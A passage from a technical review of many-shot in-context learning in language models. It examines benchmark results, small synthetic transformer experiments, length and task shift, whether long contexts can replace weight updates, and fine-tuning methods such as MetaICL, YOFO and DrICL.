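Llama's mistakes at 128,000 tokens suggest a broader problem than failing to combine examples. On mathematics problems, it often looped through the same reasoning. When calculating the number of ways to choose two items from nine, its answer was 42, though it had correctly given 36 at shorter lengths. Its news summaries ran longer than the one sentence the task called for. A model that makes such mistakes would probably do badly on any long prompt that required reasoning, with or without demonstrations.

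Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama's performance declined because it was trained too little at such lengths. Its long fine-tuning examples averaged about 38,000 tokens. The results for Qwen2 count against length shift as a general explanation. Qwen2 was trained on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens, and its developers extended the window to 128,000 by adjusting position signals without further training. Yet the 72-billion-parameter version lost only 3 points from its all-sample peak, though Zou and colleagues point out that it may have stayed level by ignoring the additional demonstrations.

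### Inferring a rule from many examples

A clearer test of learning would use a rule that the model can learn only from the prompt and that one similar example doesn't reveal. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from programming exercises. A typical function counts the steps needed to reduce a number to zero by halving it when it is even and subtracting 1 when it is odd. The prompt gives only inputs and their outputs, such as 68,037 and 23, and the model must predict the output for a new input.

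Yan and colleagues took functions from three collections of beginners' programming problems. For each function, GPT-4o wrote a program that generated 20,000 example inputs and 10 slightly harder test inputs, and running the function on these gave the outputs. They dropped functions for which one answer was right at least half the time, so that a model could not score well by repeating the same answer. They also dropped functions for which none of five leading models ever gave a right answer. This left 693 functions with 6,930 test questions.

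They then used features such as the difficulty of the rule to select a core set of 300 functions for which extra examples should help most. They tested 15 models on 4 to 2,048 demonstrations and required answers to match exactly. The table gives accuracy on the core set for six of the models, calculated from figures that Yan and colleagues report for a related experiment.

| Model | 16 demonstrations | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
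|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.2 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 64 to 256 raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points in any of these models. Adding more lowered accuracy considerably for Claude and Mistral and slightly for the others. Prompts that exceeded the context window cannot explain this, since they made up only about 1 per cent of the total or less at 1,024 demonstrations. The core set may exaggerate the early plateau because it was selected to favour functions on which accuracy was likely to improve by 128 demonstrations, but the curves also levelled off on the full set.

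The benefit depended on the kind of rule. Extra examples helped most when the function replaced characters in a string, perhaps because every character in an example provides evidence about the rule. They sometimes hurt performance when the rule was simple, as with the halving function. Yan and colleagues observed that the models made overcomplicated guesses in those cases.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models failed to locate useful demonstrations or failed to combine them. They lengthened a prompt of 16 demonstrations in two ways, either repeating all 16 equally or repeating a single one until it filled most of the prompt. Both versions contained the same information, but the second made the other 15 demonstrations much harder to find. If locating demonstrations were the main difficulty, models should have done worse on the second version, but they generally did not.

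New demonstrations did better than either kind of repetition, and their advantage grew as the prompt got longer, which is good evidence that models can combine information from many examples. Beyond 512 demonstrations the advantage shrank, even for the Gemini models, whose context windows had plenty of room left. Yan and colleagues conclude that too many separate pieces of information distract the model. The repeated prompts held the same number of demonstrations, so a simple penalty for length or format would have affected them too. It is still possible that models combine examples less well over unfamiliar distances.

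Yan and colleagues gave some examples outputs that belonged to other inputs. Accuracy fell only slightly when up to an eighth of the examples were wrong, and many models still did reasonably well when three quarters were. A model that copied the output of the single best-matching example would be wrong about as often as its examples were. The models' robustness therefore suggests that they fit a rule to many of the examples, though they may also recognise common functions from a few correct ones.

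The same researchers asked six models to write the function as a program, which a computer then ran on the test input. If the models usually found the rule but made mistakes in applying it, programs should have raised accuracy. With 1,024 demonstrations, GPT-4o scored 55.6 per cent with programs and 55.2 per cent when it answered directly, and both Gemini models did slightly worse with programs. Most of these three models' errors therefore probably came from failing to infer the rule. Mistral, however, gained 10 points with programs.

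### Whether testing steers training towards retrieval

Yen and colleagues found that up to 2024, developers mostly evaluated long-context models with perplexity or synthetic tests such as needle tests. Developers extend the context window while they still have a base model, and most benchmarks of realistic tasks require a model that follows instructions, so needle tests and perplexity were often the only measures available when developers chose their long-context data. Many-shot prompts would also have worked at that stage, because the demonstrations show a base model what to do.

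Test scores also appear to influence the choice of training data. Olmo 3 and Mellum2 compared long-context data mixtures by their RULER scores, and the word-counting tasks in Olmo 3's long documents closely resemble RULER's. This resemblance doesn't prove that the tasks were written to raise the score. Counting words isn't retrieval, so if RULER shaped this part of the data, it encouraged practice at combining information as well as finding it.

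Other recipes focus more clearly on retrieval, such as the vision-language mixture of mostly fact-finding questions. It did best of the mixtures compared, but a different one might have done best on a benchmark with more all-sample tasks.

HELMET gives little support to the inference that such training makes models worse at learning from demonstrations. If practice at retrieval had this effect, models that retrieve well should tend to do badly on many-shot prompts, but the correlation between the two scores is slightly positive. ProLong and the August version of GPT-4o did very well on both. The comparison could still miss some harm from the training, because better models tend to be better at everything. It also covers only classification, where practice at finding similar examples should help.

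In at least one case, choosing a model by its RULER score would have meant choosing the weaker one for all-sample tasks. Hsieh and colleagues measured RULER scores at 128,000 tokens of 66.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 53.7 for Qwen2 72B. On ManyICLBench's all-sample tasks at that length, Llama scored 18.6 and Qwen2 48.2. The comparison is imperfect because Zou and colleagues ran ManyICLBench on compressed versions of both models, which store each weight in fewer bits. In a separate check on Llama, compression lowered some scores but barely changed the trend with length.

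Comparing two finished models can't show how testing affected their training. A direct experiment would train two versions of the same base model, choosing the long-context data for the first by needle scores and for the second by scores on all-sample tasks. If the second version learned better from many demonstrations of unfamiliar tasks, the choice of test would be the cause.

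## Small transformers with a known training distribution

Because the training data of most commercial models are not public, some researchers study distribution shift in small transformers that they train from scratch on data they generate. They know the length of every training prompt and the probability of every task, and they can change one of these at a time when they test the model. The tasks are simple and numerical, which limits what researchers can learn from them about language.

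### A transformer trained only on demonstrations

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, devised the experiment that many later studies build on. Each prompt demonstrates one hidden rule, which consists of 20 random weights. A demonstration pairs a list of 20 random numbers with the output

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

The rule's weights and the inputs all came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each prompt ended with a new list of inputs, and the model had to predict the output. Every training prompt used a new set of weights, so the model could do well only by working out the rule from the demonstrations. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it trained on 32 million prompts of up to 41 input-output pairs, with no text.

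Twenty demonstrations are enough to determine 20 unknown weights exactly, so least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear rule, has no error from that point on. The transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. It can't have done this by reusing a similar rule from training, because Garg and colleagues estimate that the closest of the 32 million training rules would give an error of about 0.2.

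They then gave the same model prompts that differed from its training data. In one test, the inputs in all the demonstrations shared the same pattern of positive and negative signs, while the question usually had a different one. When the patterns differed, no demonstration was much like the question, so relying on the nearest ones would have worked badly. The model's error with 40 demonstrations was still only 0.004. It had learned to fit a rule to the demonstrations as a whole, whereas language models that sort bank messages seem to rely mostly on the closest matches.

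Unfamiliar inputs caused more error than an unfamiliar rule in experiments by Garg and colleagues. With 40 demonstrations, the error was 0.028 when they tripled the rule's weights and 0.58 when they tripled the inputs, although both changes triple the outputs.

In another test they added random noise to the outputs, which had always been exact in training. The error rose as the number of demonstrations approached 20, then fell as more were added. Least squares has the same weakness, because with about as many noisy examples as unknown weights it fits the noise along with the rule. The best method for noisy data pulls the estimated weights towards zero, but training on exact outputs gave the model no reason to learn this. Extra demonstrations therefore did harm at only half the trained length, because the outputs were noisier than in training and not because of the prompt's length or format.

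### An exact formula for length shift

A simpler network makes it possible to calculate the effect of length shift exactly. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analysed a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, trained on linear rules like those above. They proved what such a network computes once its training has converged. With standard normal inputs and exact outputs, a network trained on prompts of N demonstrations answers a question x with

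ŷ = c (ŵ · x),  ŵ = (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ,  c = N / (N + d + 1),

where M is the number of demonstrations in the test prompt and d is the number of inputs in each. The average ŵ is an estimate of the rule's weights. The constant c makes the answer smaller, which is sensible when the estimate is unreliable. It depends on the length of the training prompts and stays the same whatever the length of the test prompt.

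The expected error follows in a few steps. If the true weights are w, the answer is wrong by (cŵ − w) · x, and the square of this averages |cŵ − w|². For normal inputs, ŵ averages w, and |ŵ|² averages |w|²(1 + (d + 1)/M). Multiplying out the square and dividing by |w|² gives the relative error,

c²(1 + (d + 1)/M) − 2c + 1 = (1 − c)² + c²(d + 1)/M.

The last term comes from the randomness of the demonstrations and vanishes as their number grows. The term (1 − c)² doesn't depend on M, so adding demonstrations can't reduce the error below it. The table gives the relative error for d = 20.

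| Demonstrations per training prompt | 40 in the test prompt | 200 | 2,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.344 | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| 200 | 0.439 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0.514 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

For the network trained on 40 demonstrations, increasing the prompt from 40 to 2,000 demonstrations lowers the error from 0.344 to 0.123, and after that the curve is almost flat. A network trained on 2,000 demonstrations has an error of 0.010 on the same prompts, so length shift accounts for more than nine tenths of the remaining error. The flat curve alone therefore doesn't show that further demonstrations are redundant. The network trained on 40 has c = 0.66, so it still shrinks its answers by a third even when its estimate of the weights is nearly perfect.

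At every test length in the table, the network trained at that length does best. The network trained on 2,000 demonstrations does worst with 40, because it gives too much weight to an unreliable estimate. Uzunoglu and colleagues similarly found that training language models with long windows lowered their accuracy on short texts, though probably for other reasons.

In this formula, the error falls as M grows for any N, so length shift can make performance level off but can't make it decline. However, the network averages all the demonstrations equally, so distance and competition for attention can't harm it as they might harm a language model.

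A single layer also learns poorly even without length shift. With 40 demonstrations in both training and testing, its error is 0.344, while Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model reached 0.0006. The formula therefore shows that length shift can cause a plateau, but it gives little indication of how high the plateau would be in a deeper network.

### Efficiency within and beyond the trained length

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured the drawbacks of longer prompts in transformers the same size as Garg and colleagues'. Each hidden rule was a sum of sine and cosine waves with 1 to 10 frequencies and random weights, and the outputs contained noise. They trained the transformers on prompts of up to 50 demonstrations and then gave them up to 100. They repeated this in nine scenarios with different amounts of noise and different sizes of weights.

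They compared the transformers with Bayesian model averaging. This method makes a prediction for each possible number of frequencies, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how probable its number is given the demonstrations. When the learner knows how the rules were generated, no other method has a lower expected error at any prompt length.

Joo and Klabjan divided the number of demonstrations the transformer needed to reach a given level of error by the number the optimal method needed. The ratio was at most 1.1 on easy targets, which took about 19 demonstrations. It rose to around 1.2 for harder targets and 1.45 for the hardest, which means the transformer needs 87 demonstrations where the optimal method needs 60. The transformer's error still fell with more demonstrations, so it became less efficient but not less accurate.

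Simpler statistical methods, which pick one number of frequencies and ignore the other possible numbers, did worse than the transformer with few demonstrations and better with many. On the hardest targets, the transformer failed in about a fifth of scenarios even with three times as many demonstrations as the best method needed.

Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. If so, it should appear within the 50 trained positions, and it does, though only slightly. The error that the transformers reached at 50 demonstrations corresponds, on average, to a ratio between 1.1 and 1.2. The ratio rises from there to 1.45 for targets that usually took more than 50 demonstrations to reach, and so needed prompts longer than any in training.

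That timing might suggest length shift, but a constant gap between the two methods would produce the same rise. Suppose that after t demonstrations the optimal method's avoidable error is A/t and the transformer's is A/t + ε. To bring the error down to q, the optimal method needs A/q demonstrations and the transformer needs A/(q − ε), so the ratio is

q / (q − ε).

This ratio is 1.1 when the target is 11 times the gap, 1.2 when it is 6 times the gap and about 1.45 when it is 3.2 times the gap. A target equal to the gap cannot be reached. The ratio rises steadily even though nothing changes at the 51st demonstration. In the experiment, the gap stayed within a modest range up to 100 demonstrations, and error showed no obvious break at 50 except in two noisy scenarios.

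It is less clear that the gap is intrinsic. Training on longer prompts, with 100 or 200 demonstrations, reduced it considerably, especially on long test prompts. Using larger models also reduced it, although it never disappeared. The original models' gap grew sharply beyond 100 demonstrations, twice their training length, as expected from a shift in prompt length.

Joo and Klabjan also prove that inefficiency has to grow as targets get harder, except under conditions they consider unlikely. But their proof assumes that the gap never falls below some positive value, which they defend partly by arguing that a transformer won't improve by itself at lengths it never trained on. The proof therefore assumes some length shift, and it doesn't show how efficient a transformer would be if its training covered every length at which people used it. The experiments suggest that the inefficiency is small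 at familiar lengths and that greater length adds a lot to it only well beyond them.

### Which unfamiliar rules a model can learn

Even in the single-layer network, task shift can be harmless or can make demonstrations useless. The network's error formula holds for any linear rule, including one with weights very unlike those in training. If the rule isn't linear, Zhang and colleagues show that the network approaches the best linear approximation to it when prompts are long enough in both training and testing. For the rule y = x₁² − 1, that approximation is always zero, because x₁ and −x₁ give the same output. Even a million demonstrations would teach the network nothing about this rule, and training on longer prompts wouldn't help.

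In deeper networks, the range of learnable rules depends on training data as well as architecture. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to infer functions of a single number. One model saw only multiples of a single cosine wave, and its error grew as the test functions mixed in two other waves. Another saw multiples of each of the three waves but never a mixture of them, and its error was still negligible on every mixture.

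Kwon and colleagues prove a similar result for a single-layer network. If the weights of all the training rules lie in one flat subspace of the possible weights, as a plane lies in three-dimensional space, then with long prompts the network keeps only the part of its estimate that lies in this subspace. For a new rule at an angle θ to the subspace, the lost part accounts for sin²θ of the output's variance, which is a quarter at 30 degrees and half at 45, and extra demonstrations don't recover it. When training also includes rules from a second, perpendicular subspace, the network keeps both parts and can learn any rule between the two.

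This result depends on prompt length too. Kwon and colleagues guarantee an error within δ of the noise if the number of demonstrations in each training prompt is greater than

(2r + 2σ² + 1)(r/δ − 1),

where r is the dimension of each subspace and σ² is the variance of the noise, and if test prompts are at least as long. For five-dimensional subspaces and no noise, 100 demonstrations are enough to bring the error below a tenth of the output's variance. Bringing it below a hundredth takes about 1,090. Learning an unfamiliar combination of familiar rules may therefore require long prompts in training.

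Being a combination of the training rules can't be enough to make a new rule learnable for deeper transformers, although Kwon and colleagues suggest that this generally explains success on apparently new tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on rules from caps of a ten-dimensional sphere. Even a cap extending only 15 degrees from the pole contained ten independent directions, so any linear rule is a combination of rules from that cap. Yet the transformers needed a much wider cap before they could learn distant rules. Those trained on narrow caps had apparently learned that the rules came from a particular region, which helped them beat least squares on short prompts when the rule came from inside the cap.

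The number of training rules mattered as well as their variety. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on 4 to 2,048 rules from caps of various widths. Models trained on too few rules failed on every new rule, even those inside the cap.

Models trained on the widest caps did better on distant rules than ideal inference from their training data would allow. A Bayesian learner with the training distribution as its prior would give no probability to any rule outside the cap, however strongly the demonstrations supported it. At best it would choose the nearest rule inside. With a cap of 135 degrees and a test rule 175 degrees from the pole, the nearest rule is 40 degrees away, and the relative error is 2 − 2 cos 40°, or about 0.47. The transformers' error was close to zero because they had not matched the training distribution too closely.

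Task shift can also slow learning without preventing it. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions computed by small random neural networks, then tested it on linear rules. Its error was 0.34 with 20 demonstrations, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100. Least squares needs only 20 demonstrations to reach zero error.

Results from language data are less encouraging. Kwon and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found experimentally that in-context learning could generally solve only tasks from the training distribution. Kwon and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the variety of training tasks. This explanation is plausible but hard to test on a large language model, because there is no agreed way to measure the angle between two language tasks.

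### What carries over to language models

The synthetic experiments contain no format shift, because their training prompts consist entirely of demonstrations. Long runs of demonstrations are rare in a language model's input, so if this format is the main difficulty with many-shot prompts, these experiments would not have shown it.

The prompts are also short. In Garg and colleagues' setup, each demonstration takes two positions, one for the inputs and one for the output, so 100 demonstrations occupy only 200 positions. Joo and Klabjan's transformers had no position encoding, and the single-layer networks treat all demonstrations alike. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when relevant demonstrations are tens of thousands of tokens apart.

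The error floor in Zhang and colleagues' formula is probably too high for real models. Their network trains on prompts of one length and uses the same constant c for every test prompt. A language model trains on texts of many lengths, and a deeper network can learn to adjust its answers to the number of demonstrations. Garg and colleagues scored their model's prediction after every demonstration in a training prompt, so it was trained to predict from different numbers of demonstrations.

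Joo and Klabjan defend the simplified setting by noting that earlier findings from it have carried over surprisingly well to real tasks, though they accept that this can't be shown precisely. Their main example is a study of how to optimise transformers during training, which gives little reason to expect a ratio of 1.45 in a language model sorting bank messages.

Still, whether or not the small-transformer setup is realistic, a flat curve doesn't prove that the later demonstrations are redundant. Testing whether length shift flattens the curves of language models requires experiments on language models. EvaLM's improvement after tuning on longer sequences is some evidence that it does.

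The synthetic results are less useful for explaining why performance can fall as examples are added. On prompts up to twice the trained length, the networks' errors mostly level off, except in the test with noisy outputs.

### Whether a longer context can replace weight updates

A wider dispute concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training, as a person does in a new job. A model with fixed weights could do this only through its context. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. In his view, pre-training and reinforcement learning, combined with in-context learning, "may just be enough" to produce systems with the abilities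 of a country full of geniuses. He added that he didn't know for sure, and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning itself.

Amodei sees longer contexts as an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory to run them. When the interviewer mentioned that models get worse in very long contexts, Amodei suggested that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they offer to users. The synthetic results give this length-shift explanation some support, since training on longer prompts lowered the error on long test prompts. But Amodei gave no measurements, and he has a commercial interest in the answer.

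How much experience fits in a context depends on how a system records it. At 30,000 tokens of written notes a day, a million tokens would last about a month. If an agent records its work as screenshots, a million tokens cover half an hour at most, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. The article also describes longer contexts as one possible route to continual learning.

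Sceptics argue that no context would be long enough, because a network with fixed weights can't reproduce what a learning algorithm does by updating its weights over a long period. To illustrate their argument, suppose a program learns an Atari game by trial and error, starting from random play and updating its weights a million times. A transformer is trained to predict the program's moves at every stage, then plays from the beginning with its weights frozen. To keep improving as the program did, the transformer would have to carry out the equivalent of a million weight updates in its activations.

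A predictor with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs and find the learning algorithm itself, but a transformer is limited to the closest approximation its layers can compute. Sceptics accept that it could imitate the learner at one stage or over a short stretch. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) supports the second possibility by constructing a linear attention layer that has the same effect as one step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in ordinary training. A network of 12 such layers could perform about 12 steps. Having the model write out its reasoning gives it more computation, but sceptics think this doesn't change the conclusion, because the weights stay fixed.

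Counting steps is not a strong argument by itself, because a trained network may reach the same result in fewer steps. Given 100 demonstrations of a function computed by a random neural network, Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.17 after a single pass through its layers. A new neural network trained on the same examples by a form of gradient descent had the same error. On decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method for fitting such trees.

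But Garg and colleagues trained each transformer on a vast number of prompts from the same family of functions they tested it on. The sceptics have a stronger argument about knowledge unlike anything in training. They doubt that a model given a textbook on an entirely new science in its context could understand the subject well enough to criticise and extend it. The single-layer network has a simple version of this problem, since it can learn any linear rule from its prompt but not y = x₁² − 1.

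In chess, a more practical example, a language model can pick up the rules from its prompt, but it doesn't learn to play like the best humans from the amount of experience a human player needs, and larger models don't seem to be getting closer. This is compatible with in-context learning being sufficient in principle. A network that passed its intermediate results back through the same layers could do much longer computations, and reinforcement learning might teach models to use very long contexts better.

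Amodei and the sceptics are partly talking about different shifts, since training on longer contexts addresses length shift, while the sceptics mainly worry about an extreme form of task shift. We can't infer from either position what happens in an ordinary many-shot prompt. Learning to label bank messages from a few thousand examples requires no new concepts, and fine-tuning on those examples takes far fewer weight updates than learning a game from nothing. A plateau on such a task is therefore weak evidence for the sceptical view, and steady improvement would be weak evidence that context can replace years of learning.

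A fairer test would use a game invented after the model's training, with a growing record of play. One copy of the model would be trained on other records of the same length and then given this record in its context. A second copy would have its weights updated on the record. If the first copy learned only the rules while the second became a strong player, task novelty would be the likely obstacle. If the first copy improved for a while and then stopped, well within the context length it was trained on, it would more likely have reached a limit on how much a fixed network can learn from its context.

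## Training models on many-shot prompts

The most direct way to test the out-of-distribution explanation is to train an existing language model on many-shot prompts for some tasks and evaluate it on others, as several teams have done. If models fall short because the form of the prompt is unfamiliar, this training should help most on prompts with many demonstrations, and a copy of the model trained on the same examples in short prompts should improve much less.

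Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of training, with short prompts, in *MetaICL*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) to answer the last of 17 examples of a task after seeing the other 16 with their answers. Training on 61 tasks raised its average score on 26 other tasks from 38.2 to 43.3. A copy trained on the same tasks without demonstrations scored 35.6, but they also tested it without demonstrations, so it may have scored lower only because it had no examples to use.

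*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that models trained on demonstrations depended even less than other models on whether the demonstrations had the right labels, and even more on their format. The paper hypothesizes that this training encourages a model to use whatever is easiest to exploit in the demonstrations. Higher scores after this training therefore don't necessarily mean that the model learns more from the demonstrations.

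### Scoring every answer in the prompt

He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Fine-tune Once*, extended the method to many-shot prompts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, each filled with examples from one dataset. A sequence held 212 examples on average. MetaICL's loss counts only the last answer,

L_last = −log P(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, xₙ),

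where each x is an input and each y its correct output. With long sequences this is wasteful, because the model processes 32,000 tokens to learn from one answer. He and colleagues instead add up the loss on every answer:

L_all = −Σₖ log P(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ), for k = 1 to n.

The first term trains the model to answer without demonstrations, the sixth to answer with five, and the last to answer with n − 1. A transformer computes all these predictions in one pass. He and colleagues estimate that their training took 2.2 billion tokens, and that covering every number of demonstrations with separate sequences would have taken 237 billion.

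Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better?*, designed a loss meant to stop accuracy from falling at high shot counts. Their method, DrICL, minimises

L = (1 + α) L_many + (1 − α) L_zero,

where L_zero is the loss on the same answers when the model cannot attend to earlier demonstrations. With α = 0.2, the many-shot loss counts one and a half times as much as the zero-shot loss. DrICL also multiplies the loss Lₖ on each answer by

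exp((Lₖ − L_ref) / γ),

where L_ref is the loss on an answer from the preceding block of ten, and γ is 11.

Zhang and colleagues intend this weighting to reduce the influence of noisy demonstrations. But as written, it gives more weight to answers with a higher loss, and a wrong label would usually have a high loss. The effect is small, because an answer whose loss is 2 above the reference gets a weight of only 1.2.

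### Results on held-out datasets

He and colleagues trained on 29 datasets and tested on 14 others, all from five families: classification, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), question answering, mathematics and summarisation. The table gives each version's best score across all the numbers of demonstrations tested. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for summarisation, where they measure overlap in wording with a reference summary.

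| Training | Clinic-150 | Banking-77 | Inference | Questions | Mathematics | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 55.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 43.5 | 30.1 |
| No demonstrations | 88.6 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 44.2 | 28.8 |
| Five demonstrations, loss on all answers | 96.1 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Many-shot, loss on last answer | 96.4 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 46.7 | 30.4 |
| Many-shot, loss on all answers | 96.8 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 47.8 | 30.8 |
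| Many-shot, loss on all tokens | 95.0 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 43.8 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the test task | 97.8 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 51.6 | 33.0 |

Many-shot training with the loss on all answers did better than training with short prompts in every column. It also closed more than half of the gap between the original model and task-specific fine-tuning, except in summarisation. The task-specific models were each trained on 4,000 to 18,000 examples, while the many-shot prompts contained about 20 to 1,200.

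The versions trained on short prompts provide a control that MetaICL lacked. He et al. say they gave every version an equivalent number of examples, and they tested all of them with many-shot prompts. On Banking-77, training without demonstrations raised accuracy by 28 points, training with five added another 3, and many-shot training added only 1.3 more. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from the model becoming familiar with long runs of demonstrations.

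The original model's score on Banking-77 is also strange, because it scored 90.8 per cent on Clinic-150, which has about twice as many labels. The model may have been answering in the wrong format, a problem that any of the training versions could have corrected.

Many-shot training mattered more outside classification. Its gain over training on five demonstrations made up 44 per cent of the total gain in inference, about half in mathematics and nearly three quarters in question answering, but was only 2 to 3 points. The mathematics test, GSM8K, has 1,319 problems. If He and colleagues used them all and the scores are treated as independent, the 2.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.9 points. With the longest prompts, the gain was only 1.1 points.

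Changing the objective to score every answer instead of only the last had a modest effect, adding 0.3 to 1.5 points. This comparison is uncertain because He and colleagues may not have fully matched the number of scored answers. They say the last-answer version needed about 200 times as many sequences to do so, but that would be at least 128 billion tokens.

Counting the loss on all tokens, as ordinary pre-training does, almost removed the benefit outside classification. This is evidence against the idea that the many-shot format alone is the obstacle. The model still trained on long runs of demonstrations and practised the transition from one label to the next input, which Mao and colleagues consider rare in pre-training text. Yet in every column it did worse than the version trained on five demonstrations, probably partly because inputs contain far more tokens than labels, so most of the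 training signal went to predicting the inputs. Adding many-shot documents to ordinary pre-training data might therefore help much less than fine-tuning on the answers.

### Leaving out a whole family of tasks

Training on other classification datasets could help with Banking-77 even if the model learned nothing general about many-shot prompts. To check for this, He and colleagues repeated the training without any datasets from the tested family.

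Accuracy on Banking-77 was still 88.0 per cent. The model also kept some of its gain on question answering (81.8 per cent) and mathematics (45.4), but its summarisation score fell to 29.6, slightly below the original model's. Many-shot training still beat training with five demonstrations by 0.5 to 2.6 points, so part of its advantage seems to transfer between kinds of task. However, the scores for Clinic-150, Banking-77 and inference are identical to those of the last-answer version in the main results, which may be a copying error.

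When the training data contained no classification tasks, the many-shot version did worse than the original model on classification with fewer than about 200 demonstrations and much better with more. Format shift predicts this pattern, but the copy trained without demonstrations showed it too, so that copy's improvement on long prompts did not come from seeing runs of demonstrations in training. On Banking-77, it scored 37.2 per cent with five demonstrations, slightly below the original model's 38.7, and 83.5 at its best.

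The same applies to a decline on natural language inference. The original model's accuracy fell from a peak of 78.9 per cent to 74.7 per cent with the longest prompt. Many-shot training reduced the fall to half a point, but training without demonstrations also reduced it to less than a point.

### Training that prevents a decline

Zhang and colleagues started from models whose accuracy fell much further. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on a collection of 50 datasets called ICL-50. Its sequences hold 1 to 350 examples in up to 8,000 tokens. The table gives Llama's accuracy on three datasets not used in the training: multiple-choice science questions, scientific papers to sort by subject and German news articles to sort by topic.

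| Training | Science, 0 demonstrations | Science, 50 | Papers, 0 | Papers, 50 | News, 0 | News, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 0 |
| No demonstrations | 71 | 60 | 39 | 18 | 29 | 18 |
| Many-shot, ordinary loss | 67 | 82 | 35 | 33 | 24 | 27 |
| DrICL | 78 | 79 | 34 | 34 | 23 | 27 |

With 50 demonstrations, ordinary many-shot training scored 22 points higher than training without demonstrations on the science questions. The test had only 106 questions, but the difference is more than three times its standard error. DrICL scored 3 points, or about three questions, lower than ordinary many-shot training.

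On the other two datasets, many-shot training prevented most of the decline, but the model still learned little from the demonstrations. No version with 50 demonstrations did better than the one trained and tested without any.

Mistral's results on Chinese scientific papers show the harm more clearly because this dataset was part of the training collection. The copy trained without demonstrations scored 86 per cent when tested without them, but 54 per cent with 100 demonstrations and 7 per cent with 200. The copy given ordinary many-shot training scored 80 per cent without demonstrations and 73 per cent with 200. Both copies could already do the task without demonstrations, so the gap between them at 200 mainly reflects how well each one handled the long prompt.

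This is good evidence that distribution shift can cause a steep decline. It is weaker evidence about the original models, because fine-tuning on short prompts may have made Mistral less able to handle long ones. But the original Mistral's score also fell to zero with 200 demonstrations. Zero is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels.

DrICL reduced the fluctuations that remained after ordinary many-shot training. When classifying tweets by sentiment with 200 demonstrations, Mistral scored 76 per cent after DrICL and 51 per cent after ordinary many-shot training. But on the Chinese papers, accuracy after DrICL still dropped from 87 per cent with 100 demonstrations to 71 per cent with 200.

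The two studies differ partly because He and colleagues started with a Mistral model that kept most of its accuracy in long prompts without any training. Training therefore had little lost accuracy to recover.

### Beyond the trained length

If training teaches a general way of using demonstrations, it should still help when a prompt is longer than any in training. He et al. tested only prompts within the 32,000-token length they used in training. MachineLearningLM, a table-prediction model by Dong et al., is a better test because it was evaluated on prompts up to four times as long as its training prompts.

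Dong and colleagues generated each training table from a random network of causes and effects. Each table had 5 to 50 columns and 2 to 10 possible labels. They converted every number to an integer between 0 and 999 to save space. They placed 50 unlabelled rows after the labelled ones and computed the loss only on the model's answers for the unlabelled rows. Early in training, they kept only the unlabelled rows that a random forest, a standard method based on many decision trees, had classified correctly.

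Wide tables quickly fill the prompt. At about four tokens for each number and its comma, a row of 50 columns takes about 200 tokens. A 32,000-token sequence therefore has room for about 110 demonstrations besides the 50 unlabelled rows, and a 131,000-token prompt has room for about 600. For such tables, the evaluation prompts could be much longer than the training sequences and contain many more demonstrations.

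The table gives average accuracy on real datasets.

| Model | 8 demonstrations | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| MachineLearningLM | 58.4 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Random forest | 59.1 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 77.7 |

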